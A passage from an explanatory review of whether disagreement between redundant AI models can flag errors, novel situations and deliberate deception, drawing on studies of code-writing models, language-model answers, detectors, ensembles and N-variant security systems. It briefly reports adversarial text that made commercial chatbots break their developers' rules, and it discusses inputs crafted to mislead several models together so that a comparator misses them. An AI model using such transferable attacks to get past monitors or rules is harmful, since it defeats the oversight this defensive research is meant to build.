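Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. This drop overstates what a typical program gains from voting, because one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs failed about 173 times on average. Voting can overrule one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs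 share.

A July 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues covers more tasks. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. On ordinary tests, 66% of the pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the figure was 72%.

Nogueira and colleagues then read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out why. One problem asked whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs for it showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of the programs had the same underlying flaw. They relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of examining its layout. The researchers call this an illusion of diversity. The different failure patterns still have some value for a warning system, because programs that share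 a flaw but fail on different inputs will disagree.

### Language models that answer questions

When language models answer questions directly, their wrong answers are often recorded, so researchers can check whether two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a separate set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

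These percentages are direct estimates of m, the probability that two wrong outputs match. With four options, an average pair of models would give no warning on 60% of the questions both got wrong. Ten options reduce the problem, but much less than you would expect from the number of wrong answers.

Using one model to check another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same answers.

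More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. It reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This may not be directly comparable with the 60% above, because the 87% could be the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, which would be higher than the rate at which pairs of models match.

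A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. Manrique and colleagues conclude that polling several models doesn't help, which is fair if the aim is to get an answer automatically. The results look better for a warning system, because all 15 models were wrong on only five of the about 48 questions that the vote got wrong. On the other 43 or so, at least one model was right, so a comparator would have flagged the disagreement.

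Some of the 15 models were right and others wrong on 205 of the 305 questions, and the majority was wrong on only about a fifth of those. It was wrong on five of the remaining 100. The majority was therefore about four times as likely to be wrong when the models disagreed, but an operator who checked every disagreement would have had to look at two-thirds of the questions.

The five questions that every model got wrong show that a question itself can cause models to fail together. One asked about a government resolution whose text the models had not received. In two others, the right choice was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a specific answer.

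When answers are numbers, two wrong modules could in principle err in opposite directions, and their disagreement would reveal the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities like the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Fifteen small and medium-sized open models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 problems. The study measured error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

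Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into a part that a model repeats every time it answers the same problem and a part that varies between attempts. The repeated part made up 91% of the variance for the median model. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore reduced its error by only 1.7%, whereas averaging unbiased answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. Like identical copies, the answers shared most of their error, even though they differed slightly.

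Different models also erred in similar ways. All fifteen tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers allowed for this, different models' errors on the same problem still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key could make models seem to share errors, since models that were all correct would be marked wrong together. But an audit found possible mistakes in only 5.5% of the problems, and removing those problems made little difference.

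Adding more models can't remove errors of this kind. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied a mathematical model in which every module is right with probability α and a correlation ρ links the errors of every pair. They proved that as the number of modules grows, the error rate of even the best way of combining them approaches a floor:

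Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each module is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the floor is about 12%. This is the share of cases so hard that most modules get them wrong.

The floor applies to the combined answer, not to disagreement. In the same mathematical model, no case is so hard that every module is certain to fail, so a large enough panel will nearly always contain a module that gets a hard case right. But it will also nearly always contain one that gets an easy case wrong, so a comparator that flags any difference would flag almost every case.

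### Object detectors

In vision systems, researchers can change the model and the camera separately. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) did this in a driving simulator. It compared five different detection models processing images from the same central camera with a single model processing images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart.

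They used two measures, both counted object by object. Coverage is the share of detections that at least one module gets right, and certainty is the share that all modules get right. Detections outside coverage are errors common to every module. Coverage minus certainty is the share that some modules get right and others get wrong, where a comparator could raise a flag.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Certainty | All modules wrong | Some right, some wrong |
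|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 80.6% | 80.6% | 19.4% | None |
| One model, five cameras | 90.3% | 68.7% | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| Two models, one camera | 90.4% | 72.5% | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| Five models, one camera | 95.6% | 62.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% |

Adding a second model reduced common errors as much as adding four cameras. The comparison is somewhat biased against the extra cameras, because the researchers scored every view against the objects visible from the centre, and the side cameras could not see all of them. All five were also ordinary colour cameras facing the same direction. The experiment did not include a radar or infrared sensor, which would differ from a camera much more than neighbouring cameras differ from each other.

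Nagao and Machida also tested all 21 possible pairs of seven models. Three of the models were YOLO detectors, and when two of these were paired, both were wrong on about 15% of detections. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, were both wrong on only 7%. But the worst pair, at nearly 16%, combined SSD with a YOLO model. Pairing different architectures therefore reduces shared errors in many cases but doesn't guarantee it, and the same model can share few errors with one detector and many with another.

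### Which differences reduce shared errors?

Voting among AI-written programs benefits more from using different models than from using different programming languages or prompts. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much a vote among three programs improved reliability, as a percentage of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The figure was 27% for programs from the same model and 44% for programs from different models. Using different programming languages raised it from 37% to 44%, and using different prompts raised it only from 41% to 44%. The best pairing of models reached 59%, still well short of independence, and no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

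Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' four-option data, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company matched on their wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. In the larger dataset the difference was about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added another 8. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

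*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write and check software, suggests that differently built models can fail together because developers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. The paper recommends measuring independence directly and repeating the measurement whenever a model is updated. This seems right to me as a practical rule, because a supplier can replace a model without changing its name.

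Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but none of these studies isolates it. Doing so would require comparing models that differ only in their training data, and the models in these studies usually also differ in size, architecture and accuracy.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, even if they had different developers and architectures. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Strong models may avoid the simple errors that weak models share, and so fail fewer of the same tests. The multiple-choice questions that two strong models both get wrong may be those with one especially tempting wrong option. If so, better models would both be wrong less often, but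 a comparator would miss a larger proportion of those cases because the models' answers would match.

Modules built on different models can still fail together if they share a faulty input, and giving them different inputs protects against this. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), which is about groups of AI agents that decide by agreement, argues that models from different developers share a single point of failure if they all rely on the same corrupted search index, sensor feed or software tool. Modules A and B have the same kind of weakness because they share a radar track.

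There is least evidence about modules whose methods differ as much as A's and B's. Knight and Leveson's students chose their own algorithms, but they all solved the same geometric problems from the same inputs. Ron and colleagues likewise conclude that changing the agent, model and language did not produce a fundamentally different method. These experiments show that superficial differences give limited protection, but how much a designer could gain from deeper differences remains unknown.

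### Models that see one another's answers

Some systems let AI models read each other's answers and revise their own, in the hope of correcting mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with teams of five copies of the same model. After two rounds of revision, the typical spread of answers within a team fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on half or more of the problems.

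The discussion hardly improved the answers. The average error fell from 2.25 powers of ten for the combined first answers to 2.23, and the part of the error that a model repeats on each problem stayed almost the same. In a second set of runs, the researchers had copies revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. Accuracy improved by about as much, but the spread of answers nearly doubled, whereas it had collapsed after the discussion. It seems that revising produced the small gain in accuracy and that seeing other answers produced the agreement.

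This is the worst combination for a warning system, because the disagreement disappears while the errors remain. The result comes from small models without extended reasoning, and it may not hold for the strongest current ones. It also doesn't cover teams of different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran such teams, but a software error showed some of the models incorrect versions of their teammates' answers, and they drew no conclusion from those runs. Until better evidence exists, a designer can avoid the problem by having the comparator record every module's answer before any module sees another's.

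## Does disagreement rise when a situation is unfamiliar?

Most experiments find that modules disagree more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, although the increase can be too small to notice when the new cases look much like the old ones. Disagreement can warn of unfamiliar situations only if it increases in this way, and modules can fail on different cases without showing the increase.

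### Why new cases can separate modules

Training and testing push modules towards the same right answers on familiar cases but leave them free to differ on the rest. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes this idea precise by defining the set of all models whose average error on familiar data is below a small limit. Two models can disagree on a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so two classifiers that each get at most 1% of familiar cases wrong can disagree on at most 2% of them. No such limit applies to unfamiliar cases. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One model could learn to recognise the animal and another the background. Both would classify photographs like these perfectly, but they would disagree about a cow in the desert.

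But the two models may not learn different things. Lee and colleagues point out that training favours the simplest pattern, and that separately trained models share this bias. If the background is easier to learn than the animal's shape, every model may use the background and call the desert cow a camel. If every attacker in a set of radar recordings was fast, two models trained on those recordings might both rely on speed and rate a slow attack drone harmless. The drone's difficulty, θ, would then be close to 1, so the chance of a flag, 2θ(1−θ), would be close to zero.

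### Arguing Machines

In *Arguing Machines* (2019), Fridman, Ding and colleagues tested an arrangement very close to the one in the radar example. They paired an AI system with a second one trained separately for the same task and called in a person whenever the outputs differed by more than a set threshold. They treated the main system as a black box and used only its final output.

Their first test used two image classifiers, ResNet-50 as the main system and VGG-16 as the second. Both had learned to label photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their top labels differed on 11,645 (23.3%) of the 50,000 validation images, which are kept out of training. The researchers assumed that a person would review these 11,645 images and label all of them correctly, which real reviewers would not. For comparison, they calculated the result of having the person review the same number of randomly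 chosen images. In the table, a top-1 error means that the classifier's first choice was wrong, and a top-5 error means that the right label was not among its first five.

| Arrangement | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| Both classifiers combined, no review | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-50, random review | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50, review of disagreements | 10.7% | 2.8% |

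Combining the two classifiers' answers hardly helped, but using their disagreement to direct the reviewer removed more than half of the errors. The classifiers disagreed on 57.6% of the images where ResNet's top-1 answer was wrong. ResNet was wrong on 62.4% of the images where they disagreed and about 14% of those where they agreed.

The remaining 10.7% are images for which both classifiers chose the same wrong label from 1,000 options. These undetected errors make up about two-fifths of ResNet's mistakes, a large share given how many wrong labels were available. Some may not be real mistakes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so two classifiers could agree on an object that is in the photograph but is not the official answer.

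The validation images come from the same collection as the training images, so this test used familiar data. It shows that disagreement is a good sign of error, but not whether disagreement rises when a situation is unfamiliar.

The second test, on the road, compared the main system, the first version of Tesla's Autopilot, with a neural network that calculated a steering angle from the last second of video. The network had learned from 420 hours of driving with Autopilot steering. The comparator limited both angles to 10 degrees either way, rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, and added up the differences over 30 video frames, or one second. It raised a flag if the total exceeded 10, which corresponds to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees.

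Fridman and colleagues checked the flags against 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver took back control or Autopilot handed it over. They sampled one-second windows equally from periods around disengagements and from other driving, and the comparator classified 90.4% of them correctly. This figure is an average over both kinds of window, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of difficult disengagements that the system predicted. Disengagements are much rarer on a real journey than in this sample, so a far larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

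It is also unclear what caused the flags. Since the network had learned from Autopilot, a disagreement could mean that Autopilot was steering unusually for that kind of scene, or that the network did not work well there. The periods around disengagements included the second after each one, when the driver may already have been steering, so some of the differences may have been between the network and the driver. Drivers can also take over for ordinary reasons, such as leaving the motorway. The researchers also put the system in a Tesla Model S, where it displayed a warning within 200 milliseconds, but this was a demonstration without measured results.

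### Deep ensembles and shifted data

More direct evidence comes from deep ensembles, which are groups of neural networks with the same design and training data. The networks differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. They are much less diverse than modules A and B, but researchers can test many of them on data known to be unfamiliar.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. Every answer was wrong, because the networks could only choose a digit. The researchers averaged the networks' probabilities and measured how widely the average was spread over the ten digits. The average stayed concentrated on one answer for real digits, but spread out for letters as the researchers added networks.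 They saw the same pattern when they trained networks on dog breeds and tested them on other ImageNet pictures.

The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. They had never seen an I, but they all generalized from the digits in the same way. They disagreed more on letters that looked less like any digit. Disagreement therefore depended on whether a new case resembled one particular familiar class. A decoy that closely imitates an airliner would presumably produce agreement too.

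Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a much larger comparison that included photographs distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. Ensembles of ten networks gave the most trustworthy probabilities on most measures, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. In a test on newsgroup messages, only the ensembles were consistently less certain about unfamiliar topics than about familiar ones. However, every method's probabilities became less reliable as the distortion grew. The common remedy of adjusting a model's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar data did not solve this.

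Recent studies in other fields also find that disagreement grows with the size of the change. *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) trained an ensemble to analyse signals from a quantum system with one fixed setting, then varied the setting. Uncertainty almost always rose as the setting moved further from the one used in training, and the part due to disagreement was the most likely to rise.

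Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained three networks to outline brain tumours and then degraded 271 scans not used in training. Disagreement among the networks rose by 31% under severe blur and by 23% when the researchers made the scans' brightness very uneven. The uneven brightness raised a single network's own uncertainty by only about 5%, although its probabilities became noticeably less accurate.

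That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of disagreement. Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance, which squares the differences between networks, so a 23% rise means the typical difference grew by only about 11%. This is still roughly twice the single network's 5%. But these figures are averages over all the scans, so we can't tell from them how many degraded scans a threshold would catch. The researchers also created the damage artificially and applied the same pattern to every scan.

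*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) measured how well disagreement separates individual unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. The networks in the study predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, so that engineers can avoid a slow simulation. The researchers trained five networks on 3,252 cars with sloping "fastback" rears, then tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a similar overall shape, and 100 estate cars, which have a blunter rear.

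They scored the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case has more disagreement than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.88 for estate cars but only 0.56 for notchbacks. The failure on notchbacks did little harm, because the networks' pressure predictions were only 4% less accurate for them than for fastbacks. For estate cars, the error was 35% larger than for fastbacks, but disagreement was only 11% larger. An engineer could use disagreement to pick out most of the estate cars, but would underestimate how wrong the predictions were.

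Disagreement among a few modules is also a noisy measurement. Tangsali and colleagues estimate that, under ideal conditions, the spread of five networks' outputs has a random error of about 35%. The formula behind this estimate, 1/√(2(S−1)) for S modules, gives about 70% for two. So even if unfamiliar cases produce more disagreement on average, a single gap between two modules may be small or large by chance.

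How well disagreement signals an unfamiliar situation also depends on which outputs are compared. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that comparing models' full probabilities separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than comparing only their top answers, because models with the same top answer count as agreeing completely even when their probabilities differ. The paper adds that the best measure can depend on the kind of change. The size of a disagreement also doesn't show how serious an error is. In a severity-grading task, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports almost equal disagreement scores for an error of three grades (0.024) and an error of one grade (0.027).

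### Does a second model add anything?

If a single model already reports when it is unsure, a second one may be redundant. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

uncertainty of the averaged answer = disagreement + average uncertainty of the single models

They measured uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and disagreement as the variance of the probabilities across models. Suppose one model gives a radar track a 90% chance of being a threat and another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, with an uncertainty of 0.5, of which 0.32 comes from disagreement and 0.18 from the uncertainty within each model's prediction. If both models give 50%, the total is still 0.5, but none of it comes from disagreement.

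Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks and compared how much the networks disagreed on familiar images and on unfamiliar ones, which were either distorted or taken from other collections. As in earlier work, the networks disagreed more on the unfamiliar images. But the difference almost vanished when the researchers compared only images on which single networks were equally uncertain. Disagreement had risen because each network was less certain about the unfamiliar images, so it added hardly any information about whether an image was unfamiliar beyond what a single network's uncertainty already provided.

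Abe and colleagues also found that a single wide network was about as accurate as an ensemble of four smaller ones, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and that it improved on much the same images. Ovadia and colleagues had tried doubling the width of their networks and found no benefit under moderate or strong distortion. The two findings are compatible because Abe and colleagues deliberately chose a larger network that performed as well as the ensemble. They accept that training such a network is not always easy.

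These results are a serious objection to comparing several copies of one design, but they apply less clearly to modules like A and B. The networks all output probabilities, whereas a black box such as Autopilot may output only its decision, and a module that calculates arrival times doesn't estimate its own uncertainty. The unfamiliar images also belonged to the same classes as the familiar ones. Abe and colleagues tested ensembles that mixed different designs and found that their accuracy on unfamiliar images was no better than their accuracy on familiar images would predict. That experiment measured the accuracy of the combined answer, so it doesn't show whether mixed designs produce more useful flags.

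Later results are mixed on whether additional models help. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of five models that analyse networks of connected items. On parts of the network with an unfamiliar structure, the models became much less accurate, but the ensembles' probabilities were less than 3% better than a single model's on one dataset and less than 1% better on another. Shet and colleagues' results on scans support using more than one model, since a single network's confidence barely changed in response to the damage. A second model is probably more useful when the first is overconfident, as their tumour networks were.

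There is better evidence that a second opinion helps with language models, at least for detecting errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a method in which one model answers a question and a second model reads the answer without writing its own. The second model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of a word, in the answer, and the method turns these probabilities into a score called perplexity. If the second model gives every token a 50% chance, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token a 2% chance, the perplexity is 50. A high score means that the answer is unlikely according to the second model.

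This score was a better sign of error than the first model's own uncertainty on tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, and so was a related score based on how unsure the second model was at each point in the answer. Both scores need only one quick pass through the second model and no correct answers. But like the ImageNet experiment, these tests measured whether disagreement accompanies errors and did not separate new kinds of question from familiar ones. The method should also miss mistakes that both models would make, a weakness that Kim and colleagues found when one model graded others.

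### Training models to disagree

Since ordinary training may lead every model to the same simple pattern, Lee and colleagues trained their models to disagree. Their method, DivDis, uses one neural network with two or more output sections, called heads, which each give an answer. It needs a set of labelled familiar examples and a set of unlabelled examples from the new situation. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

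errors on familiar examples + λ₁ × dependence between heads on new examples + λ₂ × lopsided answers on new examples

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two penalties count. The second penalty uses mutual information, which measures how well you can predict one head's answer from the other's. Rewarding different answers would not work, because a head could rely on the same feature as the other head and always give the opposite answer. You could then predict one answer exactly from the other, so mutual information would be high. The third penalty stops a head from giving almost every new example the same label.

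In one test, every waterbird in the labelled photographs was on water and every landbird was on land, so a model could classify them all correctly from the background alone. The new photographs included birds on the opposite background. Lee and colleagues obtained labels for the 16 new examples on which the heads disagreed most, and kept the head that did better on them. On the hardest combination of bird and background, that head was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Choosing the better of two ordinary networks in the same way gave 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ.

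Lee and colleagues wanted a single accurate model, so they discarded the other head. A warning system would keep both and flag their disagreements. In the radar example, one head might rely on speed and another on manoeuvres, so they would disagree about a slow drone flying an attack pattern. This would address the main weakness of ordinary ensembles, but Lee and colleagues did not test disagreement between heads as a warning.

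The method also needs examples of the new situation before it arises. The examples don't need labels, but nobody can collect them for an attack that nobody has seen. Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave a classifier an extra class for unfamiliar objects. The classifier had learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines and keyboards. Models trained to disagree on one kind of new case may likewise agree on another.

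### Measuring novelty directly

A designer can also measure how unusual a case is without comparing any answers. *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications* (Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay, 2024) describes several such detectors. One uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the familiar data relative to how much that data varies in each direction. An aircraft speed 50 knots above average is unremarkable if speeds vary widely, but highly unusual if they hardly vary. Another detector, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after only a few splits.

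Distance detectors can respond even when every module gives the same wrong answer, which is their main advantage. Their main drawback is that they also respond to harmless novelty. A new type of airliner might be far from anything in the training data but still easy for both A and B to classify, so a distance detector would raise a false alarm and a comparator would not. A distance detector can also miss an error on a familiar kind of case, which a comparator might catch.

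In practice, many detectors measure distance using features that a neural network has learned, which weakens their main advantage. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54. In larger tests, using only the most relevant features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the relevant features differed from one kind of novelty to another, so a designer who does not know which kind will occur cannot choose them in advance.

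Li and colleagues are just as critical of detectors based on uncertainty. A model's uncertainty can be high for a familiar photograph that shows two objects, or low for an unfamiliar one. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors that used a single model's uncertainty missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

They also argue that ensembles become worse at detecting novelty as their training data grows, because with enough familiar examples the models settle on the same solution and stop disagreeing, even though unfamiliar cases still exist. Their demonstration used a simple statistical model on top of one network's features, so it does not show how quickly this happens in real ensembles. The argument is also weaker for modules built by different methods. With more data, A and B would still use different methods, one calculating arrival times and the other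 comparing with stored profiles, so they could still disagree about a new aircraft.

Tangsali and colleagues compared an ensemble with a Gaussian process on the same cars. A Gaussian process is a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, again measured in learned features. They also tested the Gaussian process on aircraft wing sections at steeper or shallower angles to the airflow than those used in training. In that test they had no ensemble and compared the Gaussian process with a single network run repeatedly with random parts switched off.

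| Unfamiliar cases | Disagreement | Distance-based uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Notchback cars | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Estate cars | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Wing sections at new angles | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The figures are AUROC values. Disagreement did better than distance on new car shapes but worse on new airflow angles, though the last row uses a weaker form of disagreement than the other two. The wing test changed a single number beyond its usual range, which may be easier to measure as a distance than a new shape is. A designer would have to test both measures on the kinds of change the system is likely to meet.

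The two can also be combined. When Li and colleagues added a distance score to an uncertainty score, detection improved for some models and datasets but showed no clear gain on others. Pitale and colleagues propose running several detectors and taking a majority vote. As with modules, a vote can overrule the one detector that was right. Letting any single detector trigger an alarm avoids this but causes more false alarms. If A and B both gave a slow new drone a low score, a detector that compared the drone's speed and size with past tracks might be the only part of the system to respond.

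## Can disagreement reveal deliberate deception?

Disagreement can reveal a deception that misleads some modules but not all. Suppose an adversary chooses a flight path that makes module A rate an attacker as harmless, and let t be the share of such paths that also mislead module B. If the modules give yes-or-no outputs, the system flags 1 − t of the deceptions that work on A. A designer can try to lower t by using sensors that measure different things, or by building the modules so that the same deception can't work on both.

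### Sensors that measure different things

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the timing of radio signals, so false signals can make it report the wrong place. Engineers call this spoofing. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation without outside signals, and adds them up from a known starting point to estimate the vehicle's position. False radio signals don't change those measurements, so the two position estimates should move apart.

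How quickly the comparator flags spoofing depends on the inertial unit's own errors, which build up over time. If an aircraft's inertial estimate can drift by up to 2 kilometres an hour, the comparator has to allow a gap of that size after an hour to avoid false alarms on ordinary flights. It would flag spoofing that moves the reported position 5 kilometres in ten minutes, when the allowance is only about 0.3 kilometres, but may well miss a shift of 1 kilometre over an hour. The comparison therefore limits how far a deceiver can shift the position unnoticed, and a more accurate inertial unit tightens the limit.

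Many navigation systems use satellite positions to correct the inertial estimate. This improves accuracy in normal use, but during spoofing it can pull the inertial estimate toward the false position until the two modules agree. Designers can preserve the warning by keeping a separate, uncorrected inertial estimate.

Imagine a decoy made from a small drone, with reflectors that make it look as large as a fighter on radar. A module using radar labels it "fighter", while a module using an infrared sensor detects too little engine heat and labels it "small drone", so the flag appears. An adversary could add a heat source, but imitating both physical properties makes the decoy heavier and more expensive. Missile-warning crews compare satellite and radar reports for much the same reason. The flag doesn't prove deception, since cloud can also weaken the infrared signal from a real fighter.

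### Programs that one attack cannot defeat together

Computer security has produced a stronger version of this idea, in which t is zero for certain attacks. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) proposed running several variants of one program, altered automatically so that a given class of attack cannot succeed on all of them at once. John Knight, a co-author, had earlier run an experiment with Leveson showing that separate teams don't reliably produce programs with separate faults. One component copies each input to every variant, and a monitor compares what the variants do. If they diverge, the monitor stops them and restarts them in a known safe state.

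In the simplest example, two variants use different parts of the computer's memory. Every valid address begins with a 0 in one variant and with a 1 in the other. Some attacks depend on making a program use a specific address that the attacker supplies. Both variants receive the same input, so they receive the same address, which is invalid in at least one of them. That variant crashes, and the monitor detects the crash. Knowing exactly how the system works doesn't help the attacker, because no address can begin with both a 0 and a 1.

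The guarantee depends on two properties. The first, normal equivalence, means that the variants stay in matching states on ordinary inputs, so they don't diverge without a cause. The second, detection, means that any attack of the given class that compromises one variant must put another into a state that the monitor flags as abnormal. Cox and colleagues also built variants that each accept only instructions carrying that variant's own tag, which exposes attacks that insert new instructions. In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues extended the method to a class of attacks that corrupt data.

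Attacks outside the chosen classes can still succeed. Separating the addresses doesn't stop an attack that uses only relative positions in memory, and tagging doesn't stop one that reuses the program's own instructions. Putting several protections into the same two variants can weaken all of them, so Cox and colleagues recommend n + 1 variants for n protections.

Normal equivalence is also hard to establish for real software. In the first prototype, which ran the variants on separate machines, even a harmless difference such as a time stamp on a web page could cause a divergence. A later version removed most such differences. In that version, running the variants with separated addresses reduced the amount of data that a heavily loaded web server could deliver by 48%, mainly because the computer had to do the same work twice.

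A divergence on a harmless input can still be worth investigating. Co, Davidson and colleagues (2016), in *Double Helix and RAVEN*, describe one in a later system built on the same principle. They first assumed that their changes had broken the program, but then found a memory bug in the original that had caused no visible failure on the same inputs.

N-variant systems and N-version programming protect against different things. The variants in an N-variant system are made from one program and contain the same flaws, but an attacker needs a different input to exploit a flaw in each variant. The variants also share the program's logic, so an attack that misuses the logic may affect all of them. N-version programming uses separately written programs, which might diverge on such an attack, though nobody can guarantee it. Cox and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running two variants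 of one web server alongside a different server.

Giving modules A and B a similar guarantee would be hard, because a designer would need to identify a property that every deceptive flight path must have, and then build the modules so that no path with that property could mislead both. Without such a property, the designer has to measure t.

### Inputs that mislead several models

For learned models, t can be large. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and the same altered image often misleads other classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) traces this finding to Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015). Zou and colleagues (2023) reported a similar effect in language models. Text developed using openly available models also made commercial ones, including ChatGPT and Claude, break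 their developers' rules.

Gupta and colleagues explain why different internal workings may not help. Networks trained on similar data learn similar relationships between inputs and outputs, even if they represent the data differently inside. In the extreme case, where two networks compute the same function in different ways, any altered input that misleads one must mislead the other equally. A change made directly to one network's internal values, however, usually has a different effect when made to the other. A comparator receives only outputs, so comparing these two networks would give no warning, however different they were inside.

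They also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Images altered to produce one particular wrong label worked about as well on classifiers that had not been used to make them. This is a problem for systems that rely on detailed labels, because an adversary who chooses the wrong answer in advance can make the errors match.

Greater differences between models do seem to help. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves for a simple class of models that the more similar two models are, the better misleading inputs transfer between them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure the effect across a whole pool of models:

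systemic robustness = fewest inputs that together mislead a chosen share of the pool ÷ number of models in the pool

Suppose the pool has 20 models and the chosen share is 85%, or 17 models. If one input misleads all 17, the measure is 1/20, or 0.05. If each input misleads only one model, 17 inputs are needed and the measure is 17/20, or 0.85. In a test on handwritten digits, a pool of models with different architectures scored much higher than pools with a single architecture.

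Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then took 20 of the more diverse models and trained them further on labels from a single "teacher" model. Each model became hardly any easier to mislead, but the number of inputs needed to mislead most of the pool fell substantially. Testing each model separately would not have revealed this. Groups of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower on this measure than the corresponding groups without that training. The method may miss a smaller set of inputs that would work, so the true scores could be lower still. A comparator that flags any disagreement is harder to evade than these scores suggest, because an adversary must mislead every module with the same input.

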